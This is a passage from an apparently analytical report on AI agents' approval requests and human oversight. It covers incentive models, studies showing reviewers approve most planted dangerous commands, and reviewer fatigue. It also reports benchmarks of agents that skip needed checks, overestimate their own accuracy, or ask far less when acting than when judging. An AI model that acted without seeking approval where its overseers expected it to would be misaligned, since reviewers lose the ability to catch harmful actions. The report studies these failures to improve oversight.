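How much the agent and the human can disagree depends on the potential condition. In a single decision where the human can only approve or stop an action, the condition requires both to value the action equally. Suppose the action is worth v to the agent and w to the human, and stopping is worth zero to both. When either player switches strategy, the potential Φ must change by the same amount as that player's payoff. Start with the agent asking and the human trusting, so the action runs. If the human switches to overseeing, the action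 stops and Φ changes by −w. If the agent then switches to playing, the action runs again and Φ changes by +v. The human can then return to trusting, and the agent to asking, without affecting the action. Φ must return to its starting value, so v must equal w. Fixed burdens for asking or overseeing cancel out over the four switches.

In this simple case, the theorem covers players who agree on what the action is worth and differ only over the burdens of oversight. Developers can satisfy both conditions by giving the two players the same reward. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that penalizes unsafe actions, requests and overseeing, and apply it only to a layer that decides whether to ask. The underlying agent is unchanged, and the designer doesn't need to know its original reward.

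The guarantee weakens gradually if the rewards are only nearly the same. Suppose each player's reward at every step is a shared amount plus a private term of at most k in either direction. If the agent switches from asking to acting and doesn't lose by it, the human can lose at most

4k/(1 − γ).

The private terms can add up to at most k + γk + γ²k + …, or k/(1 − γ), so each player's total payoff is within that distance of the shared total. Comparing two policies doubles the possible gap to 2k/(1 − γ). The proof allows for this gap twice, once between the agent's payoff and the shared total and once between the shared total and the human's payoff. It doesn't require the potential condition or the ask-burden condition.

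With k = 5 and γ = 0.9, the human could lose at most 200, much less than the 840 lost in one hazardous retrieval. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 2,000, which no longer rules out such an accident. Small disagreements therefore matter more in long tasks. Overman and Bayati also show that if the two players' total payoffs never differ by more than δ, and the agent gains more than 2δ by acting, the human gains as well.

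Both players see the full state in all of these results, so the results concern the agent's incentive to ask, not what its request reveals. When the human knows less than the agent, a shared reward doesn't guarantee informative requests, as the example of the myopic warehouse operator showed.

### How training could create a gap

In the earlier team example, where a harmful action cost $1,000, the best rule was to ask whenever the chance of harm exceeded 2.5%. Suppose that training penalises each request as if it cost $50, and that the graders notice only half of all harm, so a harmful action counts as $500 on average. The agent then learns to ask only when the chance of harm exceeds 10%. It doesn't ask about actions with a chance of harm between 2.5% and 10%, even though nobody has trained it to conceal anything.

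Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, see a gap between agents' aims and reviewers' aims in current practice. They argue that training optimises for completed tasks and human preferences, and that neither objective penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. On most benchmarks, an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asks about it.

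Some evidence suggests that rewarding completion can lead an agent to skip steps it should take. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) trained a system to answer questions with a search tool, using a reward based on the final answer. Between training steps 300 and 400, the share of runs with no search rose from 0.5% to 100%. The system gave a final answer more often, but its accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, and searching isn't the same as asking a person, so the result applies to approval requests only by analogy.

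By contrast, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* that agents trained on task reward may rely on users too much, because feedback improves the result and the user's effort doesn't reduce the reward. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each interaction reduced users' effort but could hurt performance, and none of the three penalty sizes tested improved the trade-off between the two. Penalising only consecutive requests to the user with no information-gathering in between worked better.

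Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, compared the two kinds of reward using simulated users who gave vague instructions. They scored how often an agent got the information it needed without burdening the user. Training on task success alone barely changed this score (from 43.7 to 42.5 on a software task and from 37.6 to 39.6 on a research task). Adding rewards for good questions and for respecting users' preferences raised it to 75.6 on the software task and 47.7 on the research task.

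These studies are about clarifying questions, and their results may be too optimistic for approval requests. The answer to a clarifying question often helps the agent finish the task, so even a reward for completion gives it some reason to ask. Approval seldom helps the agent finish, and a refusal may prevent it from finishing. Unless the reward also counts the harm that a refusal would prevent, the agent has nothing to gain by asking.

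Developers can correct this by rewarding good requests, but the exact rewards and penalties determine when the agent asks. Trinh and colleagues gave a model 0.3 points for a question about a real gap in its instructions and took away 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. With those points alone, asking raises the model's expected score whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of earning the 0.3 points. An additional reward for the share of gaps found lowers that threshold. The training improved both the model's questions and its success rate, including on a type of task it hadn't trained on.

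Sun and colleagues penalised an agent's questions according to the user's effort, deducting 0.5 points if the user had to do additional work to answer, such as looking through code. This discourages agents from handing over research they could do themselves. But the same penalty on approval requests would fall most heavily on warnings that take work to check, such as one about a hidden timing fault in a login module.

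## Do human reviewers read requests as evidence, and how does volume affect them?

A good escalation rule achieves little if the reviewer approves everything the agent asks about. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how carefully people read permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

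The testers stopped 143 of the planted commands (13.6%), while the classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop compares different people. If the vendor planted the commands at a set time, for example, the testers who had answered 50 prompts by then would have been the ones who clicked fastest.

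The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers stopped 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. Adding the testers' review to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. But a person who saw only the few commands a classifier couldn't settle might read them more carefully.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had none of their own code at stake. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, found the result about people believable, but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting hostile instructions.

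Some evidence also comes from real work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison also has weaknesses: users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

The study also leaves open whether people treat an agent's decision to ask as evidence. Claude Code's permission prompts come from fixed rules, so a prompt gives the reviewer no information beyond the command itself. The testers erred by missing what was on the screen, not by drawing the wrong conclusion from being asked.

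### When it makes sense to approve without reading

Reading a prompt is worthwhile if the harm it prevents on average exceeds the value of the reader's time. Suppose that a careful reading takes 30 seconds, worth 50 cents, and always reveals a dangerous command, which would otherwise cause $1,000 of damage. Reading is worthwhile if more than one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a developer who read 100 prompts a day would spend $50 of her time to prevent $10 of damage on average, so she would be right to approve them all unread.

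The 97% approval rate doesn't show which case applies, because users reject harmless commands they don't want and approve some dangerous ones. But the contrast with plans suggests that people direct their attention sensibly. Plans often depend on preferences only the user knows, and users who reject 39% of them have good reason to keep reading them.

Users' settings support this. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users have decided, perhaps wrongly, that the prompts aren't worth answering.

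Some loss of care during a session is also reasonable. Suppose a tester starts out believing that one prompt in 20 is dangerous, about as firmly as if she had already seen 20 prompts and one was dangerous. After 50 harmless prompts, her estimate should fall to about one in 70. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% could therefore be learning rather than fatigue.

Learning can't explain why testers missed five in six of the early commands. These were clearly dangerous, so a two-second glance should often have been enough to catch them. At the same hourly rate, a glance costs about 3 cents and would be worth it even if only one prompt in 30,000 were dangerous. The testers may not have bothered because they had little to lose, but that wouldn't be true of a developer working on a live database.

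Asking even a careless reviewer can be worthwhile if enough of the requests concern harmful actions. In the earlier team example, the agent makes 575 requests at $5 each, and 80 of them are about harmful actions that would each cost $1,000. A reviewer who stopped 13.6% of the harmful actions and no harmless ones would prevent about $10,900 of harm for $2,875 of interruptions. If she stopped 5%, she would prevent $4,000 of harm. The agent should stop asking only if she catches fewer than 3.6%. But if the agent chose its 575 requests at random, only about 6 would concern harmful actions, and a reviewer who caught 13.6% of those would prevent less than $800 of harm.

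### Do people allow for what they don't see?

An overseer usually sees a selected sample of what an agent does. In the running example, 14% of the requests concern harmful actions, but only 1% of all the agent's actions are harmful. An overseer who judged the agent by its requests alone would think it 14 times as dangerous as it is. Most economic models assume that people correct for this kind of selection (Esponda and Vespa, 2018, *Endogenous sample selection*), but experiments suggest that many people don't.

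Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. A participant first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed her all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as her guess, adding others only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

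In one round, the first number was 150, so nearly everyone guessed "above 100". The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so they would be 70 on average. The best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110, whereas the visible numbers alone average 130. Participants estimated 119 on average. A control group saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, so they had the same information without having to infer any of it from what was missing. Their average estimate was 110.

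Many participants were far from the average. When Enke sorted them by the method that best fitted their answers, 60% made either the full correction or none. Feedback on six practice rounds didn't reduce the error, but a hint to think about the unseen numbers cut it by about half, which suggests that many people could make the correction but didn't think to.

People were also more likely to forget the hidden numbers when the visible ones were harder to average. Enke compared a version in which every high number was 130 with one that had six different high numbers, such as 104 and 148. A hidden low number was always 70 in both versions, so correcting for it was equally easy, but participants neglected to do so more often in the harder version. An overseer working through a long shell command may likewise have little attention left for why the agent asked about this command and not the previous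 forty.

In that experiment, a computer followed a fixed rule. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, instead studied human senders who chose whether to disclose what they knew to a receiver. The senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. In theory, receivers should treat missing evidence as a bad sign, as in the earlier example of attached test results, so withholding shouldn't benefit senders. An earlier version of the paper reports that senders disclosed less often than equilibrium theory predicts.

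Jin and colleagues found that senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld. Tong's warehouse robot similarly doesn't ask because it correctly predicts that the operator will ignore the request. But the senders gained from the receivers' mistakes, while the robot and the operator both lose.

Repeated feedback helped in the disclosure game, but an overseer gets very little feedback on cases where the agent doesn't ask. A request brings the action to her attention, so she often learns how it turned out. If the agent acts without asking, she may hear about the action only when something breaks.

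### How much neglect does it take to cause harm?

The "cursed" players described earlier ignore completely what other people's actions reveal. In 2005, the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed *cursed equilibrium*, in which players predict each other's actions correctly but may neglect only part of what those actions reveal. A number χ, between 0 and 1, measures the neglect. For a reviewer who receives a request, the model gives

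estimated harm = (1 − χ) × (correct estimate) + χ × (estimate if she ignored being asked).

With χ = 0 she follows Bayes' rule, and with χ = 1 she is Tong's myopic operator.

How much neglect a team can tolerate depends on the quality of the requests. In the earlier example of a reviewer with her own quick check, a flagged request has a 33% chance of being harmful, but she would estimate 3% if she ignored the fact that the agent had asked. She should stop the action if the chance is above 25%, so she makes the right choice only if χ is below about 0.26. With slightly more neglect, she approves every flagged request, just as she would if she ignored the agent's judgement altogether.

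Tong's operator has far more room for error. The warehouse robot asks only about hazards, so a request should raise her estimate of a hazard from 30% to 100%. An operator who minds the hazard stops the retrieval if her estimate is above 34%, and it will be unless χ is above 0.94. Even if hazards were as rare as one in 100, she would stop it for any χ up to 0.67. So if a robot never raised a false alarm, its requests would fail as warnings only if the operator ignored most or all of the information in them.

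Enke used a similar scale to measure how much participants neglected hidden numbers, and they averaged roughly 0.5. Averaging numbers is a different task from reviewing approval requests, so this figure isn't an estimate of χ for those requests. If reviewers were split as Enke's participants were, some would use requests correctly and others would ignore them as evidence, so a rule designed for the average reviewer would suit few of them.

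### Alarms and rare dangers

Alarm researchers distinguish *compliance*, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which means carrying on as normal when it doesn't. For someone overseeing an AI agent, compliance means taking the agent's requests seriously, and reliance means leaving its other actions alone.

False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, while missed dangers should mainly reduce reliance. In the earlier variant where the agent asks about 40% of harmless actions, the chance of harm after a request falls to 2%, but the chance after silence barely changes, from 0.2% to 0.3%. If the agent instead asked about only 40% of harmful actions rather than 80%, the chance of harm after silence would triple to 0.6%, and the chance after a request would still be 7%. A reviewer who judges an agent only by its false alarms has no reason to notice that harm after silence has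 become more likely.

Rare dangers are a separate problem, because people become worse at spotting things they seldom see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on this *prevalence effect*. In visual searches, people miss more targets when 10% or fewer of the images contain one, and they decide more quickly that nothing is there. Researchers have found the effect in laboratories, in simulated airport screening with trained staff, and in breast cancer screening.

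Selective asking could help here. In the running example, only 1% of the agent's actions are harmful, but 14% of the actions it asks about are, which is above the range where the effect usually appears. The extra false alarms would lower that share to 2%. The reviewer would have more requests to read and would probably be worse at finding the dangerous ones.

Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the prevalence effect also appears when an AI system hands cases to people. They asked 226 participants to sort 150 images of galaxies, all deferred by an AI system, into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Smooth galaxies made up 50% of the images for one group, 90% for another and 10% for the third. People did worse on the *common* type, which is the reverse of the prevalence effect. They correctly identified 62% of smooth galaxies when most of the galaxies were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when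 few were.

The researchers' explanation is that participants expected a more even mix, so after a long run of "smooth" answers they began to doubt themselves and switched, often wrongly. A reviewer with the same expectation might stop a harmless action just because she had approved so many in a row. This mistake seems unlikely with coding agents, since few developers expect half of all commands to be dangerous, and Anthropic's testers erred heavily towards approval. The effect of an uneven mix may therefore depend on what the reviewer expected.

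Accuracy in the galaxy experiment also didn't change over the 150 images. People don't always get worse as they review more cases, at least in a short task where every item needs a real decision.

### What people do when an AI defers

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, the wildlife study mentioned earlier, measured the effect of telling people that an AI system had handed them a case. The 198 participants looked for animals in photographs from the Serengeti. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when a message said that the AI had deferred. The AI had deferred on every photograph, and half of them contained animals, so the message gave no clue to the right answer. The researchers suggest that people inferred the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder.

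This is a helpful response to a request, but it isn't the inference team theory calls for. The response also depended on what else people saw. Showing them the AI's own guess lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. When the guess was wrong and appeared without a note that the AI had deferred, people were right only 41.9% of the time. An approval request always includes something like a guess, because it shows the action the agent wants to take. The researchers doubt that their specific results will hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise.

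The later study of clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, was less encouraging. An AI system gave 259 clinicians separate predictions for three possible causes of a patient's breathing failure, and withheld those likely to be wrong. When it withheld one, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. They gave unnecessary treatment about equally often, 41% of the time compared with 40%.

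The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction was not evidence for or against the patient having the condition. They also rated these cases as harder, so they seem to have noticed the difficulty without making better decisions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference formally.

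The clinical study differed from the wildlife study in that the clinicians still saw the AI's other predictions, which may have drawn attention away from the missing one. A coding agent that asks about one command while running twenty others without asking creates a similar situation.

### A reviewer who tires

So far, the reviewer's skill hasn't depended on how many requests the agent makes. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops this assumption. In the model, the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is

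r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the number she can handle before she tires. With C = 25, she stops every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Her chance of stopping one is 90% at the 30th request and 50% at the 50th, and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

An AI system gives each action a risk score, and the system escalates every action above a threshold. If the threshold is high, dangerous actions go ahead without review. If it is low, the reviewer is tired by the time many of them reach her. As the escalation rate increases, safety therefore rises at first and then falls. Turan simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents:

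| Requests before she tires | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that rate | Dangerous actions that go ahead if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest rates are high because Turan chose mostly hard cases and labelled two-thirds of the actions as needing approval or blocking. In ordinary work, where most actions are harmless, the best rate would probably be much lower.

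The formula also shows when one more request is worth making. After the reviewer starts to tire, each request lowers her chance of stopping every later dangerous action by 2 percentage points. If p is the chance that the current action is dangerous, and k is the number of dangerous requests still to come, asking makes the team safer only if

p × r > 0.02 × k.

If she would stop this action 80% of the time and five dangerous requests are still to come, the agent should ask only if p is above 12.5%. Near the end of the session, with only one to come, the threshold drops to 2.5%. The best rule therefore depends on both the action and what the agent expects to happen later.

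Turan states that the fall in safety follows from an assumed fatigue curve, not from measurements of people. Turan credits earlier work for the idea of an expert who tires, including *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which trains a system to decide when to hand cases to a person as that person's performance changes. That paper also relies mainly on simulated people, and it assumes every case is equally tiring.

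The rate for Anthropic's testers began at about 17%, below the level at which Turan's reviewer ends, and fell by 12 percentage points, compared with 80 for hers. If the testers' rate fell in a straight line over the first 50 prompts, each prompt would lower it by 0.24 points. With five dangerous requests to come, the agent should then ask at the start of a session only if p is above about 7%. This figure is rough because some of the fall may reflect differences between testers, but it suggests that volume matters even when people are inattentive from the start.

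Fatigue may also build up over months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI erodes the skills that oversight needs. They draw on studies of AI use and other kinds of automation, which link heavy use to weaker critical thinking and less practice at the underlying task. This complicates the case for fewer requests, because people who rarely need to intervene lose touch with what the system is doing. The reviewer of an agent that seldom asks may be rested but out of practice. Turan's model leaves this out, because its reviewer performs best when she has had no requests to review.

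### Several agents, one reviewer

When one person oversees several agents, each request also delays the others. Wang and colleagues study this for agents that can either search old records for missing information or ask the person, who can answer one question at a time. They prove that ranking questions by a score based on urgency and on how likely the agent is to find the answer itself does not always give the best order, whatever formula is used for the score.

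Their counterexample has three agents. Each period of delay costs 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. A single search has a 75% chance of finding the answer for A, a 10% chance for B and no chance for C. A search costs 0.01, and asking and getting an answer costs 0.10 in total.

Suppose only A and B are waiting. While the person answers one agent, the other searches and, if the search fails, asks her in the next period. The first period costs 5.11 in either order. If she answers A first, B has a 90% chance of still needing her, which adds 0.9 × 1.10 = 0.99. If she answers B first, A has a 25% chance of still needing her, which adds 0.25 × 4.10 = 1.025. She should answer A first because that order adds less.

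Adding C reverses the order:

| Waiting tasks | Total cost if she answers A first | Total cost if she answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

C always needs the reviewer. If she answers A first, B and C will probably both be waiting in the next period, and one will have to wait again. If she answers B first, A will probably find its own answer, leaving her free for C. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score based only on each task's own details can't put A first in one case and B first in the other.

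Wang and colleagues instead calculate the extra cost that each pair of tasks incurs by sharing one person rather than having one each. Suppose two agents cannot continue without an answer, delay costs 4 per period for one and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, so the extra cost is 2. A central controller adds up these extra costs to decide which agents should ask and which one the person should answer. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% lower than with three standard rules for when to ask.

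The model doesn't cover danger or fatigue, and the person's answers are always correct. But the same problem arises with approval requests. In the inequality based on Turan's model, later dangerous requests may come from other agents, so an agent can't set its own threshold correctly without knowing what those agents are doing.

Coordination also makes requests harder to interpret. If a controller holds back one agent's question because another's is more urgent, the first agent's silence may mean only that the reviewer was busy. To know what that silence implies about risk, the reviewer would need to know the controller's rule for the whole group and what the other agents were doing at the time.

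### What developers report

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers therefore seem to take the stakes into account, but only a little.

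Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after accounting for how often and how long they had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review fewer of the remaining requests closely, so they weren't using the time saved to read them more carefully.

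These habits are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues note that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. The survey didn't cover how many requests people received or whether they thought about why the agent was asking, so it can't distinguish fatigue from a sensible response to harmless prompts.

Wu and colleagues suggest several explanations for others to test. One is that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. Another is that developers who watch their agents and interrupt them when necessary pay less attention to requests because they rely on their own monitoring. If so, approving a request without reading it would be less dangerous than it seems, provided they notice problems in time. The survey tested neither hypothesis, but it found that 57% of developers watch their agents' output and step in when needed, while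 only 20% keep or check records of what their agents do. Without such records, the other 80% would find it hard to discover how often their agents should have asked but didn't.

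## How consistently do current AI agents decide when to ask?

A reviewer can learn what her agent's requests mean only if the agent follows a fairly consistent rule for when to ask. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) looked for such rules in eight language models from four families. They used large records of human decisions to build tasks in which a model had to predict, for example, whether a hotel guest would cancel, a lender would approve a loan, or readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic.

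Each prompt included a signal of how accurate a simple prediction would be, such as the fact that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate the case to a human. Every model received the same signals, so differences in how often they escalated couldn't come from differences in the information they had about the odds.

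### The best threshold and the actual ones

Escalating a case takes up the human's time, at a labour cost of c_l. Implementing a wrong prediction has a larger cost, c_w, and implementing a right one costs nothing. If the prediction has a probability p of being right, implementing it costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. The model should therefore escalate when

c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which means p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

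If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 75%. By the same formula, the agent in the earlier team example should ask when the chance of harm is above 2.5%.

In the main test, the prompts didn't mention costs, so the results show each model's default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. The last column below gives the cost of error that would justify that threshold, calculated by applying the formula in reverse.

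| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | No value fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No value fits |

For the last two models, the fitted line stays above 50% even when the signal indicates that the prediction is certain to be right. Neither size nor family explains the pattern. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-nano is far more cautious than the larger GPT-5-mini.

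When no one has specified how bad a wrong decision is compared with an escalation, none of these thresholds is a mistake in itself. A threshold of 56% might suit film recommendations, and one of 91% might suit loans. The problem is that a developer who picks a model also picks its threshold, usually without knowing what it is.

### The same request from two agents

Two hypothetical agents follow their thresholds exactly, one at 56% and the other at 91%. Each makes 1,000 predictions, with accuracies spread evenly from 50% to 100%.

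| | 56% threshold | 91% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases escalated | 120 | 820 |
| Chance the agent is right when it escalates | 53% | 70.5% |
| Chance the agent is right when it acts | 78% | 95.5% |
| Errors that go ahead without review | 194 | 8 |

When the bolder agent asks, its prediction is right only slightly more than half the time, so the reviewer should judge the case herself. The cautious agent's prediction is right about 70% of the time, which makes it a reasonable starting point for her review.

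Across all cases, a prediction has a 25% chance of being wrong. When the bolder agent asks for approval, that chance rises to 47%, but when the cautious agent asks, it rises only to 29.5%. When the agent doesn't ask, the chance falls to 22% for the bolder agent and 4.5% for the cautious one. A reviewer who applied the cautious agent's 4.5% rate to the bolder agent's 880 unreviewed decisions would expect 40 errors, but there would be 194.

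Neither agent is efficient if an error is as bad as four escalations. With that weighting, errors and escalations together are equivalent to 894 escalations for the bolder agent and 852 for the cautious one, compared with 750 at the best threshold. Escalating everything or escalating nothing would each give a total of 1,000.

Real models don't switch abruptly from asking to acting. In the experiment, every model escalated less overall as the stated accuracy rose, but several models' escalation rates went up and down along the way. A reviewer learns much less from a gradual rule than from a sharp one. With a sharp threshold of 75%, an agent would be right 62.5% of the time when it asked and 87.5% when it acted. If its escalation rate instead fell steadily from 70% at an accuracy of 50% to 30% at an accuracy of 100%, the rate would still be 50% at an accuracy of 75%, but the agent would be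 right 72% of the time when it asked and 78% when it acted.

### Agents that misjudge their own accuracy

An agent at work rarely receives reliable information about its own accuracy. To infer what accuracy each model assumed without this information, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju recorded how often it escalated when no accuracy was stated, then found the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. For instance, if a model escalated 30% of cases when no accuracy was stated and also 30% when told its accuracy was 85%, they took 85% as its estimate of its own accuracy.

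By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The method is indirect. Where a model's curve is bumpy or nearly flat, a small change in its escalation rate can also shift the estimate a lot.

The models' confidence in their own accuracy was largely unrelated to how readily they escalated. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, yet it was one of the two models that escalated most readily. An overseer therefore can't conclude from frequent requests that an agent has low confidence in its own accuracy.

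Overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold. If an agent with a threshold of 75% overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points, it stops asking once its true accuracy passes 65%. Under the assumptions of the last example, this raises the total cost from 750 to 790. An error of 20 points raises it to 910, because the extra cost grows with the square of the error.

A single model can also overestimate its accuracy on some cases and underestimate it on others. GPT-5-mini underestimated itself by 38 points on one type of loan case and overestimated itself by 27 points on one type of Wikipedia comment, even though its average self-estimate (80%) was close to its actual accuracy (78%). With its threshold of 53%, it would escalate those loans whenever its true accuracy was below 91%, but those comments only when its true accuracy was below 26%, which is worse than guessing. A reviewer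 handling both kinds of case would need a separate record of how the model behaves on each.

### Judging an action and taking it

Newer models vary as well. In Pochampally's benchmark, which includes versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, the ten models acted in 20% to 59% of cases where the human annotators would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of cases where the annotators would have acted. The models were between 1.6 and 3.2 times as likely to hold back when the annotators would have held back as when they would have acted, far below the ratio of 16 in the running example.

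Agreement with people doesn't show what triggers an agent's requests. Pochampally wrote a simple rule based on risky words and on phrases that suggest missing information. It agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did. Yet when one important feature of a scenario changed, such as whether a deleted file could be restored, the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the annotators most, acted equally often in both versions of each of the 12 pairs that varied the stakes. In those situations, an overseer could learn nothing from its requests about how much was at stake.

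The wording of the question also affects whether a model acts or asks. Across five equivalent wordings, the rate at which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by up to 52.5 points, while Claude Opus 4.8's rate varied by only 4.2.

An even more awkward result for overseers came when Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten asked for permission less often than when they judged a proposed action:

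| Model | Asks when judging | Asks when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

Of the ten models, Flash-Lite asked most often when judging and second least often when acting. The second test didn't show the models a proposed action or mention permission, and because the tests differed in several ways, the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the drop. Whatever the cause, a developer who used the first test to describe an agent's escalation rule to its overseer could describe the wrong rule.

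The models were much more consistent when a written policy settled whether they should act or ask. Three of them then chose correctly at least 97% of the time. Most of the inconsistency therefore seems to arise where the instructions leave the decision to the model. Those are also the cases where the overseer could learn something from a request that she couldn't work out from the policy.

Models also differ in what they would have done if they hadn't asked. *DiscernBench* (2026) compares how models handle requests in institutional settings across several configurations. In the configuration with higher review, Gemini 2.5 Flash escalated 66% to 72% of the requests it had refused in earlier configurations. That model's escalations mostly replace refusals, so an overseer who approves one may be allowing something the model would otherwise have refused. Other models escalated few or none of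 their earlier decisions.

### How often agents stop, and when

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 sessions of simulated office work in which the instructions always lacked something. The agents could ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Because Gemini never asked, whatever was missing, an overseer could learn nothing from its silence.

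Gulati and colleagues' figures don't establish their claim that GPT-5.2 asks too much. Every task had a gap in its instructions, although some gaps didn't affect the result. A fair test of needless questions would also need tasks with complete instructions.

Their evidence on timing is stronger. In a separate experiment, they supplied the missing information at fixed points in the work. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the user's real goal 10% of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, compared with 44% if they learned it halfway through and 40% if they never did. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could choose when to ask, they asked their first question 43% and 50% of the way through on average, which is late for a question about the goal. An overseer who gets such a question should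 also check what the agent has already done based on its guess.

Data from deployed agents is scarcer. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the agent stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops also increased faster with complexity than interruptions by users did. This suggests that the agent's questions are somewhat related to task difficulty. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops.

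The product has also changed since then. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users, and Claude now sometimes asks because the classifier has blocked an action. At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, about 10% of sessions include at least one such block. The February pattern may be a poor guide to what a question from Claude Code means today.

### Teaching a model when to ask

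DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to move two models towards the best threshold for errors that cost four times as much as escalations. They added a sentence stating that cost, allowed more reasoning before the answer, or did both. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the best rule:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
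| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

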